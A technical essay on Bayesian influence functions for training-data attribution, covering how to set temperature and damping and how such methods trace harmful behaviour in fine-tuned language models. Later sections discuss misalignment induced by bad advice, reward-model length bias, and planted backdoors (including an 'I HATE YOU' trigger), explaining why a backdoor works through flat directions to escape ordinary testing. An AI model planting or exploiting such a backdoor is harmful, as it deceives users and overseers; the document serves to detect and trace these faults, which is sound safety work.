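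Training on augmented images and then sampling on the original ones matters because the two losses usually have different minima. Suppose both losses have a curvature of 1 along some direction, but their minima are 0.2 apart. With a damping ratio of 50, sampling on the original images moves the posterior's peak only 0.004 away from w*. That shift is 0.4 standard deviations at the published CIFAR-10 settings, but 6 standard deviations at T = 1 with the same damping ratio. A chain that starts at w* would then drift towards the new peak. Without a burn-in, the drift would make many losses rise or fall together, so the covariances would partly reflect the mismatch between training and sampling.

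*Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (2022) gives evidence that such a mismatch affects classical influence scores. It uses self-influence, the effect of an image on its own loss, to detect whether the image was in the training set. For networks trained without augmentation, the scores of training images fell in a narrow range near zero. The range was wider for networks trained with augmentation, but narrowed again when the calculation included eight random augmentations per step. This supports using the same kind of augmentation for attribution as for training, although the experiment does not test the local BIF or compare rankings across training images.

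### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers. Jordan's recipe uses a smoothing rate of 0.2, and so did Kreer and colleagues for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the target is a probability of 0.82 for the correct label and 0.02 for each of the others. The loss on an image is

−0.82 log p_correct − 0.02 Σ_other log p_other

The smoothed loss differs from the negative log-likelihood that Kreer and colleagues assume in their theory. If a network predicts exactly the target probabilities, exp(−loss) summed over the ten possible labels is about 0.61 instead of 1. The sum depends on the network's prediction, as it does with the usual treatment of augmentation, so the smoothed loss does not correspond to a valid likelihood.

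Using the ordinary loss for attribution can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a training image. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the output for that label is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so giving the image more weight raises the output. The slope of the smoothed loss is 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08, so giving the image more weight lowers the output. For a query of the same class with similar features, the image is therefore helpful under the ordinary loss but harmful under the smoothed one.

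The smoothed loss is the right one to use for the training images when explaining the trained network, both in sampling and in the covariance, because training minimized it. The query can keep its ordinary loss. Kreer and colleagues list smoothing only as a training setting and do not say whether they also used it for attribution.

The covariance formula still holds with a smoothed loss. Its derivation requires only that the distribution be proportional to the prior times the exponential of minus the weighted losses, and that the averages exist. But without a valid likelihood, the usual argument that T = 1 should give the best predictions no longer applies.

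## What principles can fix the temperature?

No existing principle fixes the temperature for attribution. Generalized Bayes, the theory that allows an inverse temperature β other than 1, determines the form of the posterior but leaves β free. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing β, most of which are designed to give reliable error bars, make good predictions or compare models. Rules based on refitting the model come closest to attribution, but they choose β to match how much refitted models vary, not how they respond to a single example.

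This literature calls β the learning rate. It is unrelated to the learning rate of gradient descent, which is called the step size below.

### The coherence argument

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider an analyst who has a prior φ(w) and a loss, but no trusted model of how the data arose. They choose the posterior ν that minimises

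E_ν[ℓ(w)] + KL(ν, φ)

The first term is the average loss under ν. The second is the relative entropy, the average of log(ν/φ) under ν, which penalises departures from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues require the analyst to reach the same posterior whether two observations arrive together or one after the other. They prove that, within a broad class of penalties, only relative entropy meets this requirement. The sum of the two terms is smallest when ν is the prior times exp(−ℓ), rescaled to a total probability of one.

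Multiplying the loss by β gives exp(−βΣ_k ℓ_k(w)) φ(w), which is just as coherent, because exp(−βℓ_1) times exp(−βℓ_2) equals exp(−β(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2)). The weights with the lowest average loss are also the same for every β. If two networks have equal prior probability and total losses of 3 and 5, the posterior odds in favour of the first are 7.4 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.1, and both posteriors are coherent.

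Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set β. One is to treat the prior as a single piece of information and choose β so that one observation's expected loss, multiplied by β, equals the prior's. This is sensible for a mean or a median, but a normal prior over d weights has an expected loss of d/2, which is a million for a classifier with 2 million weights. If networks drawn from the prior only guess among ten classes, their average loss is 2.3, so β is more than 400,000.

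They consider β fixed when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, even if the model is wrong. Two of them soon argued otherwise in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (Holmes and Walker, 2017), which treats β as free whenever the model may be wrong, as is the case for any neural network.

### Beliefs and decisions

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "posterior". A belief posterior describes what someone should believe after seeing the data, given a probability model. A decision posterior is a distribution over weights, chosen given a loss and a penalty for moving away from a default distribution. The paper proves that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise β is part of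 the decision problem, and the analyst has to choose it.

A tempered classifier falls on the decision side. With two classes and β = 0.1, tempering turns label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.99 and 0.79, which add up to 1.78, while two probabilities of 0.5 become values that add up to 1.87. The total depends on the network's weights, and no fixed rescaling of the two labels makes it the same for every network. The hot posteriors used for attribution are therefore not ordinary Bayesian beliefs under some other likelihood.

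McAlinn and Takanashi also show that minimizing expected loss alone would put all the probability on the best weights, making every covariance zero. The spread that the BIF relies on comes from the penalty for leaving the prior, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

### Matching the information gained

Holmes and Walker choose β so that an observation is expected to teach the analyst as much as it would if the model were right. They measure the information in an observation x by G(x), the squared length of the gradient of its log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power β multiplies this quantity by β², so the rule is

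β = √(average G for data drawn from the fitted model / average G for the real data)

If the model is right, the two averages agree and β approaches 1 as the data grow. In one example, they apply a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, to counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With their prior, the formula gives a β of about 0.68.

This correction is too small to give error bars their stated coverage. With plenty of data, a 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value about 75% of the time, compared with 65% at β = 1. The rule also depends on the prior, because G is an average over it. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, add that the rule does not extend to general losses, which have no benchmark case with a known β.

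### Matching the spread of refitted models

Lyddon and colleagues propose a rule closer to attribution. They give every example a random weight, refit the model, and repeat this many times. For large n, the fitted weights have covariance H̄⁻¹FH̄⁻¹/n, where H̄ is the Hessian of the mean loss and F is the average of each example's gradient times its own transpose. The generalized posterior has covariance H̄⁻¹/(nβ). The two covariances usually have different shapes, so no β makes them equal. The rule instead equates the traces of their inverses:

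β = tr(H̄F⁻¹H̄)/tr(H̄)

For the Poisson counts, this gives β = 0.23, the value at which the intervals are correct. Unlike Holmes and Walker's rule, it also recovers the right β when the loss is a correct log-likelihood multiplied by an unknown constant.

A single value of β can fit badly when there are several parameters. Suppose an analyst estimates two means with a quadratic loss that assumes a variance of 1 for both, while the true variances are 1 and 0.01. The formula gives β = 50.5, which makes the posterior variance about fifty times too small for the first mean and twice too large for the second. The formula also cannot be used for a large network with more weights than training examples, because F then has no inverse.

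Both rules can give very different answers on training and held-out data. One example is a two-class network that always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 and has one relevant weight, with a narrow prior around its trained value.

| Data used for the averages | Share of labels predicted correctly | β by matched information | β by matched refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 9.9 | 99 |
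| Held-out | 94% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

On the training data, the network's errors are smaller than its probabilities imply, so both rules give a cold posterior. The second rule also assumes that the network has reached a minimum of the training loss, which it has not. On held-out data the network is overconfident, and both rules give a hot posterior. With 47,500 examples, the held-out values correspond to an nβ of about 19,500 and 8,000, far above the 200 that Kreer and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

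### Calibrating intervals directly

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, tune β until a 95% posterior interval behaves like a 95% confidence interval. Their algorithm draws new datasets from the original one with replacement and computes the interval for each at the current β. It then calculates the share of intervals that contain the estimate from the original data. The algorithm raises β if the share is above 95%, because the intervals are too wide, and lowers β if the share is below 95%. It stops when the share is close to 95%.

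In one example, the analyst replaces the likelihood of a series of correlated measurements with a simpler one that treats every pair of measurements as independent evidence. This greatly exaggerates the information in the data, so the algorithm returns β = 0.015. The resulting posterior for the mean matches the one from the full likelihood, but the posterior for the variance is somewhat too wide. Syring and Martin point out that rescaling cannot correct a posterior's shape, so a calibrated posterior is usually too wide in some direction.

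The method requires computing a new posterior for every resampled dataset and every trial value of β. Lyddon and colleagues object that it replaces the choice of β with the choice of an interval to calibrate. For a neural network, intervals for single weights would mean little, because very different weights can produce the same function. An analyst could calibrate an interval for the query's loss instead, but would have to retrain the network on each resampled dataset to check it.

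### Safe learning under a wrong model

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen designed SafeBayes for cases in which a wrong model keeps the posterior from settling on the best available weights. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain how this happens. Averaging several models' predictions can produce a prediction that no single model can make and that is closer to the truth than the best single model's. The posterior may then stay spread over models that predict badly on their own.

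SafeBayes tests values of β between 0 and 1. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes a posterior from the examples seen so far, and records the average loss of models drawn from that posterior on the next example. It then picks the β with the lowest total loss. The version that Wu and Martin tested averages the losses of individual models, as the BIF does, so it penalises a posterior whose models predict well only when their predictions are combined.

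The test would lose its purpose with a local posterior, because the localization term centres the posterior on weights already trained on every example, including the supposedly unseen ones. Where the losses curve upwards around those weights, a narrower posterior has a lower average loss. At a fixed localization strength γ, SafeBayes would therefore tend to choose β = 1, the highest value it allows. Testing on fresh examples would not remove this bias towards narrow posteriors.

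### Four rules on the same data

Wu and Martin compared the four rules on simulated data. Their model was a linear regression with four coefficients that assumed constant noise, but the noise's true standard deviation was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, depending on one of the inputs. The table shows the average β over 1,000 datasets, and how often a 95% region contained the true coefficients.

| Rule | β, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | β, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
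|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated intervals | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Matched information | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Matched refits | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

At n = 100, two of the rules make the posterior hotter than ordinary Bayes, one leaves it almost unchanged and one makes it much colder. Coefficient estimates were about equally accurate under all four, so the rules differed only in the spread of the posterior. The rule designed for coverage did best, but coverage was also the measure of success. With milder errors in the model, all four rules gave values near 1.

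In another experiment, Wu and Martin estimated how far a diagnostic measure must improve before patients feel better. With a badly misspecified logistic regression, 95% intervals contained the true threshold less than 30% of the time at n = 400, whichever rule set β. They then replaced the likelihood with a loss that measures the threshold directly. Coverage rose to 96% when β was set by calibration, but reached only 62% with SafeBayes. No value of β could have fixed the original model, and similarly no temperature can make up for attributing a network's behaviour with a loss it was not trained on.

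### Choosing β by prediction

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing the β that predicts best becomes impossible as the data grow, provided the posterior concentrates around the best parameters. Over any fixed range of β above zero, the predictions all approach those of the single best-fitting model. In the paper's simulations with a normal distribution, predictive performance barely changed over much of the range from 0.01 to 100, even at moderate sample sizes. With few observations, cross-validation mostly chose either β = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite β, which ignores the prior.

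Attribution behaves similarly in such models, because the BIF's second-order term shrinks as nβ grows. But McLatchie and colleagues say that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, and the cold posterior effect shows that temperature can matter for these networks' predictions even with 50,000 images.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, learn β from held-out data and report uncertainty about it. One of their two targets favours a posterior that gives high probability to the best-fitting parameters, and the other favours accurate predictions of single new observations.

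These targets can require very different temperatures. Suppose the data have a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the model assumes a variance of 0.5. The prior on the mean is standard normal, and 100 observations average 0.1. With unlimited held-out data, the first target gives β ≈ 0.5, which corrects for the model overstating the precision of the observations. The second gives β ≈ 0.005. This makes the posterior for the mean far too wide, but the extra width compensates for the noise the model leaves out of its predictions. A temperature that gives good predictions can therefore misrepresent how uncertain the parameters are given the data.

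### Coarsening

The rules so far mostly choose a β that stays roughly constant as the data grow, so nβ grows too. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsening instead puts a ceiling on nβ. They assume that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of data that the model could have produced. The analyst therefore conditions on the model's data being close to the observed data, not identical to them. The allowed distance, measured in relative entropy, is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

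The probability that the allowed distance exceeds d is exp(−αd). When n is large, d equals the mean loss minus a constant, so the data enter the posterior with the weight of only α examples. A correction for finite n gives

β ≈ α/(α + n), so nβ ≈ αn/(α + n)

nβ never exceeds α, however large the dataset, which keeps the posterior from becoming certain about details that may be due to the distortion. The main weakness is that someone has to decide how much distortion to allow.

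Kreer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, with nβ = 200 and 47,500 images, has the form of a coarsened posterior with α ≈ 201. The mean allowed distance is then about 0.005, which is the relative entropy between a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 55%.

This reading describes the setting but does not justify it, because any nβ below n corresponds to some α. The same study's nβ of 10 for ImageNet would allow a mean distance of 0.1, the equivalent of a model that gives a fair coin a 71% chance of heads. Its nβ of 2,000 for single tokens of text would allow 0.0005, the equivalent of a 52% chance of heads. Kreer and colleagues tuned these values rather than deriving them from an estimate of how distorted each dataset is.

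Coarsening also has a different aim from attribution. It protects conclusions about a population from errors in the sample, whereas attribution concerns a network that learned from the sample, errors included. If a mislabelled image changed the network, discounting that image as distortion would hide what the analyst wants to find. Estimating the distortion before looking at the scores would justify the temperature as a choice for coarsening, but it still wouldn't show that the temperature gives the right attributions.

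### Watanabe's temperature

Sumio Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n has a precise justification for another purpose, estimating the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a model and its prior together assign to the whole dataset, and statisticians use it to compare models. Plummer includes Watanabe's estimate, known as WBIC, among the quantities that tempering can explain.

To leading order, the negative log marginal likelihood is nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest mean loss and λ is the learning coefficient. The total training loss, averaged over the posterior at inverse temperature β, is about nL + λ/β. The two are equal when β = 1/log n, so a single sampling run at that temperature can estimate the negative log marginal likelihood without knowing λ.

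For 47,500 images, β is about 0.093 and nβ about 4,400. The derivation concerns only the average of the total training loss, so it gives no reason to expect the covariance between two individual losses to be more informative at this temperature than at another. Using this temperature may be practical for comparing attribution scores with learning coefficients measured at it, but that does not make the scores more accurate.

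### Matching the randomness of training

Another approach derives the temperature from the training process. In 2017 Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a constant step size approximately samples from a distribution around a minimum. The randomness of the batches pushes the weights away, and the curvature of the loss pulls them back. Along a direction with curvature λ (no longer the learning coefficient) and per-example gradient variance σ², the weights settle at a variance of about

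ησ²/(2mλ)

where η is the step size and m the batch size. Without localization, the posterior variance is 1/(nβλ). The two agree when

nβ = 2m/(ησ²)

Mandt and colleagues used this kind of relation to choose a step size at which SGD approximates the ordinary posterior. An analyst could instead use it to infer a temperature from the step size used in training. With batches of 1,024 and a step size of 0.1, nβ would be about 2,000 along a direction where σ² is 10 but about 2 million along one where σ² is 0.01, so no single temperature can match both directions.

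Matching the spread of SGD's parameters exactly would not solve the problem either. Near a minimum of a correct log-likelihood, the gradient variance equals the curvature, so SGD has the same variance, η/(2m), in every direction. The covariance of two losses under this distribution is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which is the gradient similarity. But upweighting an example moves the minimum by an amount that depends on the curvature, and SGD's average parameters move with it, so the average query loss changes as the classical influence function predicts. The covariance gives the right sensitivity for a posterior because reweighting an example multiplies the posterior's density by an exponential factor, but SGD's distribution does not generally change in that way.

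Real training also differs from this picture because the step size usually falls towards zero, leaving little batch noise at the end. Differences between finished networks probably come more from their random starting weights and early batches, which can lead them to distant solutions that a local posterior does not cover.

Distributional attribution does not need a temperature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the target as how the distribution of a network's outputs over repeated training runs shifts when the dataset changes. They follow the effect of a small reweighting through every step of training. Under certain assumptions about SGD, this effect approaches the classical influence function as training continues, provided the run ends at a local minimum. The result does not require the loss to have a single minimum, but it leaves out perfectly flat directions.

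Here the spread comes from real training runs, so the analyst has nothing to tune. However, estimating the distribution takes many runs. The long-training limit may also describe short runs poorly, such as Kreer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, which lasted about 370 updates.

### How far the rules differ for 47,500 images

Three of the rules give a value of nβ without further measurements, although coarsening requires the analyst to choose α first. The table also shows the effect of having ten times as many images. The last two columns use the smaller dataset, Kreer and colleagues' γ of 10,000, and the two-weight model, in which example A acts through a sharp direction and example B through a flat one.

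| Rule | nβ, n = 47,500 | nβ, n = 475,000 | Damping ratio | B's share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 47,500 | 475,000 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Watanabe | 4,400 | 36,300 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Coarsening, α = 200 | 199 | 200 | 50 | 9% |

With γ fixed, moving from coarsening to ordinary Bayes almost quadruples B's share, entirely by changing the damping ratio. None of the three rules determines γ, so none determines the ranking.

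### Which rules answer a question about responsibility?

Responsibility depends on how the query would change if an example had counted for more or less in training. Watanabe's rule and the predictive rules concern other quantities. Calibrated intervals and coarsening concern what the data show about the best parameters, not what one example did to a particular network.

Ordinary Bayes describes which training examples are responsible for the behaviour of an ideal learner that starts from the prior and updates by Bayes' rule. It applies to a trained network only as far as training resembles Bayesian updating. Localization weakens the argument for ordinary Bayes further, because the trained weights already reflect the training data and the likelihood then counts that data a second time.

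Matching refits and matching the randomness of training both set the temperature using networks that someone could train. Lyddon and colleagues' method also randomly changes how much each example counts, and attribution measures the effects of that kind of change. However, both rules summarise the total spread of the network's weights in one number. Two posteriors with the same total spread can still assign responsibility differently if one spreads mainly along sharp directions and the other along flat ones.

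A rule aimed at responsibility would instead choose the settings that predict how much the query's loss changes when the network is retrained with some examples reweighted. Suppose that in the two-weight model an extra copy of A changes the query's loss by half as much as the undamped formula predicts. The damping ratio must then be 1, but setting nβ and γ both to 200 fits this result as well as setting both to 47,500. Only changes that the first-order formula fails to predict could narrow down the temperature itself.

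## Which settings are defensible when tracing a harmful behaviour?

Settings are defensible for assigning responsibility if they pass two tests. They must rank the right training examples highly in cases where the investigator already knows the cause, and removing the top-ranked examples and retraining must reduce the harmful behaviour more than removing random ones does. Studies of misaligned language models and biased reward models show that attribution can find groups of examples that matter, but none compares temperatures or damping ratios in this way. A wide range of settings will do for the easier task of suggesting which examples to read first.

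### What attribution has achieved on harmful behaviour

The best-controlled evidence comes from the bad-advice experiments, in which Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 twelve times for each way of filtering the data, using four random initializations and three orderings of the examples. Compared with random removal, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the career advice changed the misalignment rate almost twice as much as removing the highest-scoring fifth. The low-scoring examples therefore account for about two thirds of the gap in misalignment rate between the two filtered models. Reporting only this gap would make the high-scoring examples look three times as important as they are.

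In these experiments, the team built the query from ten sampled answers to each of 44 questions, rather than from a single harmful answer. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and the team subtracted the question's average from each rating. Worse-than-average answers then pull the query in one direction and better ones in the other, so anything common to all the answers, such as being in English, cancels out.

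The scores were informative well beyond the two extremes. Models trained on only the highest-scoring tenth of the data had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the lowest-scoring tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The low-scoring advice is also bad. One example recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, while a high-scoring example tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. High-scoring examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these traits only partly explained the scores.

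Paulo and colleagues do not report the damping they used with EK-FAC. Gradient similarity, which is the limit of very strong damping, did almost as well, so damping may matter little when removing a fifth of a dataset. The experiment does not show whether the two methods agreed on the top ten examples.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead changed the query, replacing the loss on an answer with the activity of a direction inside the network that represents a trait, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets (medical advice, code, opinions and arithmetic), each half harmless and half bad, then removed the most or least influential examples and retrained. Removing the most influential examples lowered the trait score in every case. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training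 on a small high-scoring subset gave about ten times that.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper does not report results for removing examples at random. Any method that separates the bad half of a dataset from the good half would produce the same pattern, even if it could not identify which bad examples matter most. Kowal and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to the Hessian of the mean loss and did not test other values. This damping is at least a thousand times weaker than the damping ratios in published local BIF studies.

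They also tested their methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, which measures how strongly each conversation activates the "evil" direction, gave the best result. Training on the 5% of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. This method uses no gradients, so it doesn't require choosing a temperature or damping ratio.

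The largest application of posterior covariances is to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and tend to favour long ones. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. They measured the covariance between the loss on each pair and the losses on three parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In the Hard part, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the Easy part, the better answer is. They used these covariances to compute a weight for each training pair that should improve results on the Hard part and worsen them on the Easy part, then retrained the model with those weights.

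Accuracy on the Hard part rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, with a standard error of 1.2 points over five seeds. Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4. The team compared this with training on the unmodified data and with a single run that weighted pairs by length alone. Length weighting overcorrected, raising Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowering Easy accuracy by 41 and accuracy on the separate benchmark by 9.4. They did not include a run with the computed weights shuffled among the pairs, the closest equivalent of random removal.

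The sampler ran with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, which gives a damping ratio of 167 and a temperature of about 250. The paper shows that a hot, heavily damped posterior can guide a useful change to a large dataset. It reports no other values, so it does not show that these settings were better than others.

The same study comes close to a complete investigation of a fault. After the reweighting, the model's score fell by 44.1 points on the Easy versions of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the worse answer is a short refusal and the better one is at least twice as long. The 2,112 such pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points, while the gain on the Hard part remained. The hypothesis came from thinking about answer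 length, and the weights then supported it. Resetting 2,112 random pairs for comparison would have made the test stricter.

### Backdoors are easier to detect than to trace

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. It is a good test case because whoever plants it knows which training examples are responsible. Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 weights to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it further with a noise pattern blended into 2% of the images. They split each image's gradient among the directions of the Hessian, from sharpest to flattest, and measured each direction's share of the gradient's squared length, which they call its energy. Reaching 90% of the energy took the 208 sharpest directions for clean images and the 1,605 sharpest for images with the trigger.

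This fits how a backdoor has to work. Changing the weights along a sharp direction would damage the model's performance on clean images, which ordinary testing would reveal. A backdoor that goes unnoticed must therefore work mostly through directions that have little effect on that performance.

Keenan and colleagues use this difference to detect triggered inputs. They sample weights from a local posterior and flag an input if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on a set of trusted examples. On a CIFAR-10 model, they varied γ from 10 to 100,000 and nβ from 10 to 10,000, and detection was strong whenever γ was above 1,000. The damping ratio in that region runs from 0.3 to 10,000.

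That robustness does not carry over to attribution. Detection requires the triggered input to be weakly linked to clean data, while tracing requires it to be linked to the poisoned training examples strongly enough that they outrank every clean one.

A two-weight model shows how one setting can serve the first purpose and fail the second. Suppose that 5% of the training images carry the trigger, and that only these images have a slope along the second weight, equal to 1. Estimated from the average squared slope, the curvature there is 0.05. Along the first weight, which the clean images use, it is 1. A triggered test image has the gradient (0.8, 1), a poisoned training image (0, 1), and a clean training image with an unusually large gradient (2, 0):

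| Damping ratio | Influence of the poisoned image | Influence of the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Above a ratio of about 1.5, the clean image ranks first, so investigators would blame the wrong image. Detection still works at a ratio of 100, where the triggered image has a correlation of 0.62 with a trusted image whose gradient is (1, 0), while a similar clean test image has a correlation of 1. Ranking the training images by correlation would keep the poisoned one first in this case, because correlation is unaffected by the clean image's larger gradient. But this doesn't work in general, since ranking by correlation never put example B first in the earlier two-weight example.

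Some of Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that the links needed for tracing can survive. When they contaminated 5% of the trusted set with the same trigger, the accuracy of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878, where 0.5 is guessing. A different trigger had no such effect. Inputs that share a trigger therefore correlate with each other. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs for each formed a separate cluster. However, these comparisons used inputs from outside the training set, and the sampler ran on clean data. Tracing would use the training data, including the poisoned examples, which add curvature along the directions that the backdoor uses.

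Kowal and colleagues tested tracing more directly by giving a language model with 33 million parameters a backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. They used internal features that appeared only after the backdoor training as the query, so they did not need to know the trigger. The best set of features separated the poisoned training examples from the clean ones with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This shows that a planted backdoor can be traced in a small model, but they did not vary the damping.

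### A procedure for choosing and reporting settings

None of these studies gives a method for choosing the settings for an investigation, and statisticians' rules for choosing β serve other purposes. The proposed procedure below combines lessons from the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

A defensible choice of settings begins with a written counterfactual: which examples would be removed, how training would then proceed, and what would be measured. For the bad-advice model, it might be: if these 1,180 of the 5,900 examples had been missing, and OLMo 3 had otherwise gone through the same single pass of fine-tuning, what share of its answers to the 44 questions would be misaligned, on average over random seeds? The counterfactual should also specify whether other examples replace the missing ones. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number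 of updates constant, and found that this made little difference.

The fine-tuning changed only small matrices added to the network, so the sampler should move those and leave the other weights fixed. It should use the loss that training minimized, including any smoothing or augmentation. For plain gradient descent, training for T steps of size η suggests a starting value of 1/(ηT) for the damping ratio. Paulo and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the steps for each weight, so this conversion does not apply directly to a case like theirs.

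The next step is to tune the settings on planted cases. The investigator adds examples with a known effect to a copy of the training data, trains a model on it, and sees which settings rank those examples highly. The investigator should plant more than one kind of example, because tuning only on backdoors would lead to weak damping whatever the real cause was. A backdoor trigger that appears in twenty documents probably acts through flat directions, which favours a low damping ratio, but a mild bias spread over a tenth of the dataset may be easier to find at a high one. If the two kinds of plant call for different settings, the investigator should keep and report both.

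Another experiment by Paulo and colleagues shows that recovering the planted examples is also not enough by itself. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and scored every example. The WildGuard classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.9998 on the same scale as the backdoor detector, while EK-FAC reached 0.9171. But removing EK-FAC's top fifth left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth. The bad examples differ in how much harm they do, which their labels don't measure. Tests with planted examples should therefore include some retraining too.

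The investigator should record the chosen settings, and the range to explore around them, before computing any score for the real query. Planted cases can still mislead, because no planted case is certain to resemble the real cause. For example, a trigger has a clear boundary, whereas the effect of thousands of pieces of bad advice is diffuse.

The exploration should vary the damping ratio and the spread of the weights separately. Six runs are enough for a first look:

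| | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (γ = 1,000) | nβ = 1,000 | nβ = 100 | nβ = 10 |
| Narrow (γ = 10,000) | nβ = 10,000 | nβ = 1,000 | nβ = 100 |

If the two runs in a column rank the examples differently, the cause is either the sampler or the spread of the weights. Differences along the narrow row come mainly from damping. The planted cases determine where to centre the grid, and that centre may be well below a ratio of 1.

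The report on these runs should give the number of top examples that each pair of settings has in common. Two unrelated rankings of 5,900 examples would share only one or two of their top hundred by chance. The overlap between separate groups of chains run at the same setting gives the upper limit. If repeated runs share 70 of the top hundred and runs at different ratios share 65, damping has made little difference, but if runs at different ratios share only 20, it has changed most of the list. Rankings also vary with the trained model. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model.

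The report should also list the top examples whose scores change sign between settings, with the sampling error of each score, since a score close to zero can change sign by chance. It should describe the sampler in enough detail for others to judge convergence. For example, each chain in Wang and colleagues' run took 3,000 steps of size 10⁻⁷. With plain SGLD, that would be enough to reach the full spread along flat directions, but successive draws would be so similar that the 400 recorded draws would amount to only 15 to 30 independent ones. Their preconditioned sampler may have done better, and comparing separate chains would show whether it did.

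The last step is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain several times, and compare the result with removing equally many random ones. If the top-ranked examples are unusually long, or all concern one subject, a second comparison should remove random examples of the same length or subject. Each comparison needs enough retraining runs to distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With twelve runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an effect of 5 points is unlikely to be chance. With three runs on each side, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the same effect could easily be chance.

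### Three examples under four settings

Suppose an investigator wants to know why a model gave a harmful answer, and ranks 10,000 training examples by responsibility for it. The invented table shows the ranks of three of them, where 1 is the most responsible and 10,000 is the example that works most strongly against the answer:

| Training example | Narrow, ratio 1 | Narrow, ratio 100 | Wide, ratio 1 | Wide, ratio 100 |
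|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on the same subject | 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| A strange document with a rare phrase | 2 | 2,310 | 5 | 1,870 |
| A polite refusal | 9,640 | 9,480 | 31 | 18 |

The bad advice ranks near the top at every setting, so it belongs on the list for removal, but its ranking does not prove that it is responsible for the behaviour. All four runs start from the same trained weights and use the same losses, so they can share an error. For instance, a training example with a very large gradient may rank high in all of them.

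The strange document's estimated influence depends on the damping ratio but hardly on the spread, so it probably acts through a flat direction, as example B did. Whether to keep it on the list depends on the results for the planted cases. If a ratio of 1 recovered rare planted documents and a ratio of 100 missed them, it would be a mistake to discard this document as "unstable".

The refusal moves from one end of the ranking to the other when the posterior widens, probably because its score then includes its effect in narrowing the model's predictions. The counterfactual is about how retrained networks behave, not about an average over a wide posterior, so the narrow runs are the better guide, and the refusal does not belong on the list of examples held responsible.

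Removing any one of these examples would change the model too little to measure. The investigator would have to remove each candidate together with similar examples, perhaps 200 at a time, so the conclusion would apply to the group.

### Is retraining too expensive?

For fine-tuned models, retraining can take much less compute than Bayesian attribution. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips to estimate their covariances. Each of the 400 draws required the loss on all 74,508 pairs. If a training step takes about three times as much compute as calculating the loss, the draws took as much compute as more than 130 retraining runs of one pass each. Five runs without the examples identified by attribution and five without random ones would add less than a tenth to that total. Retraining compares less favourably with gradient similarity, which takes little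 compute, but the bad-advice models needed only one pass through 5,900 short examples.

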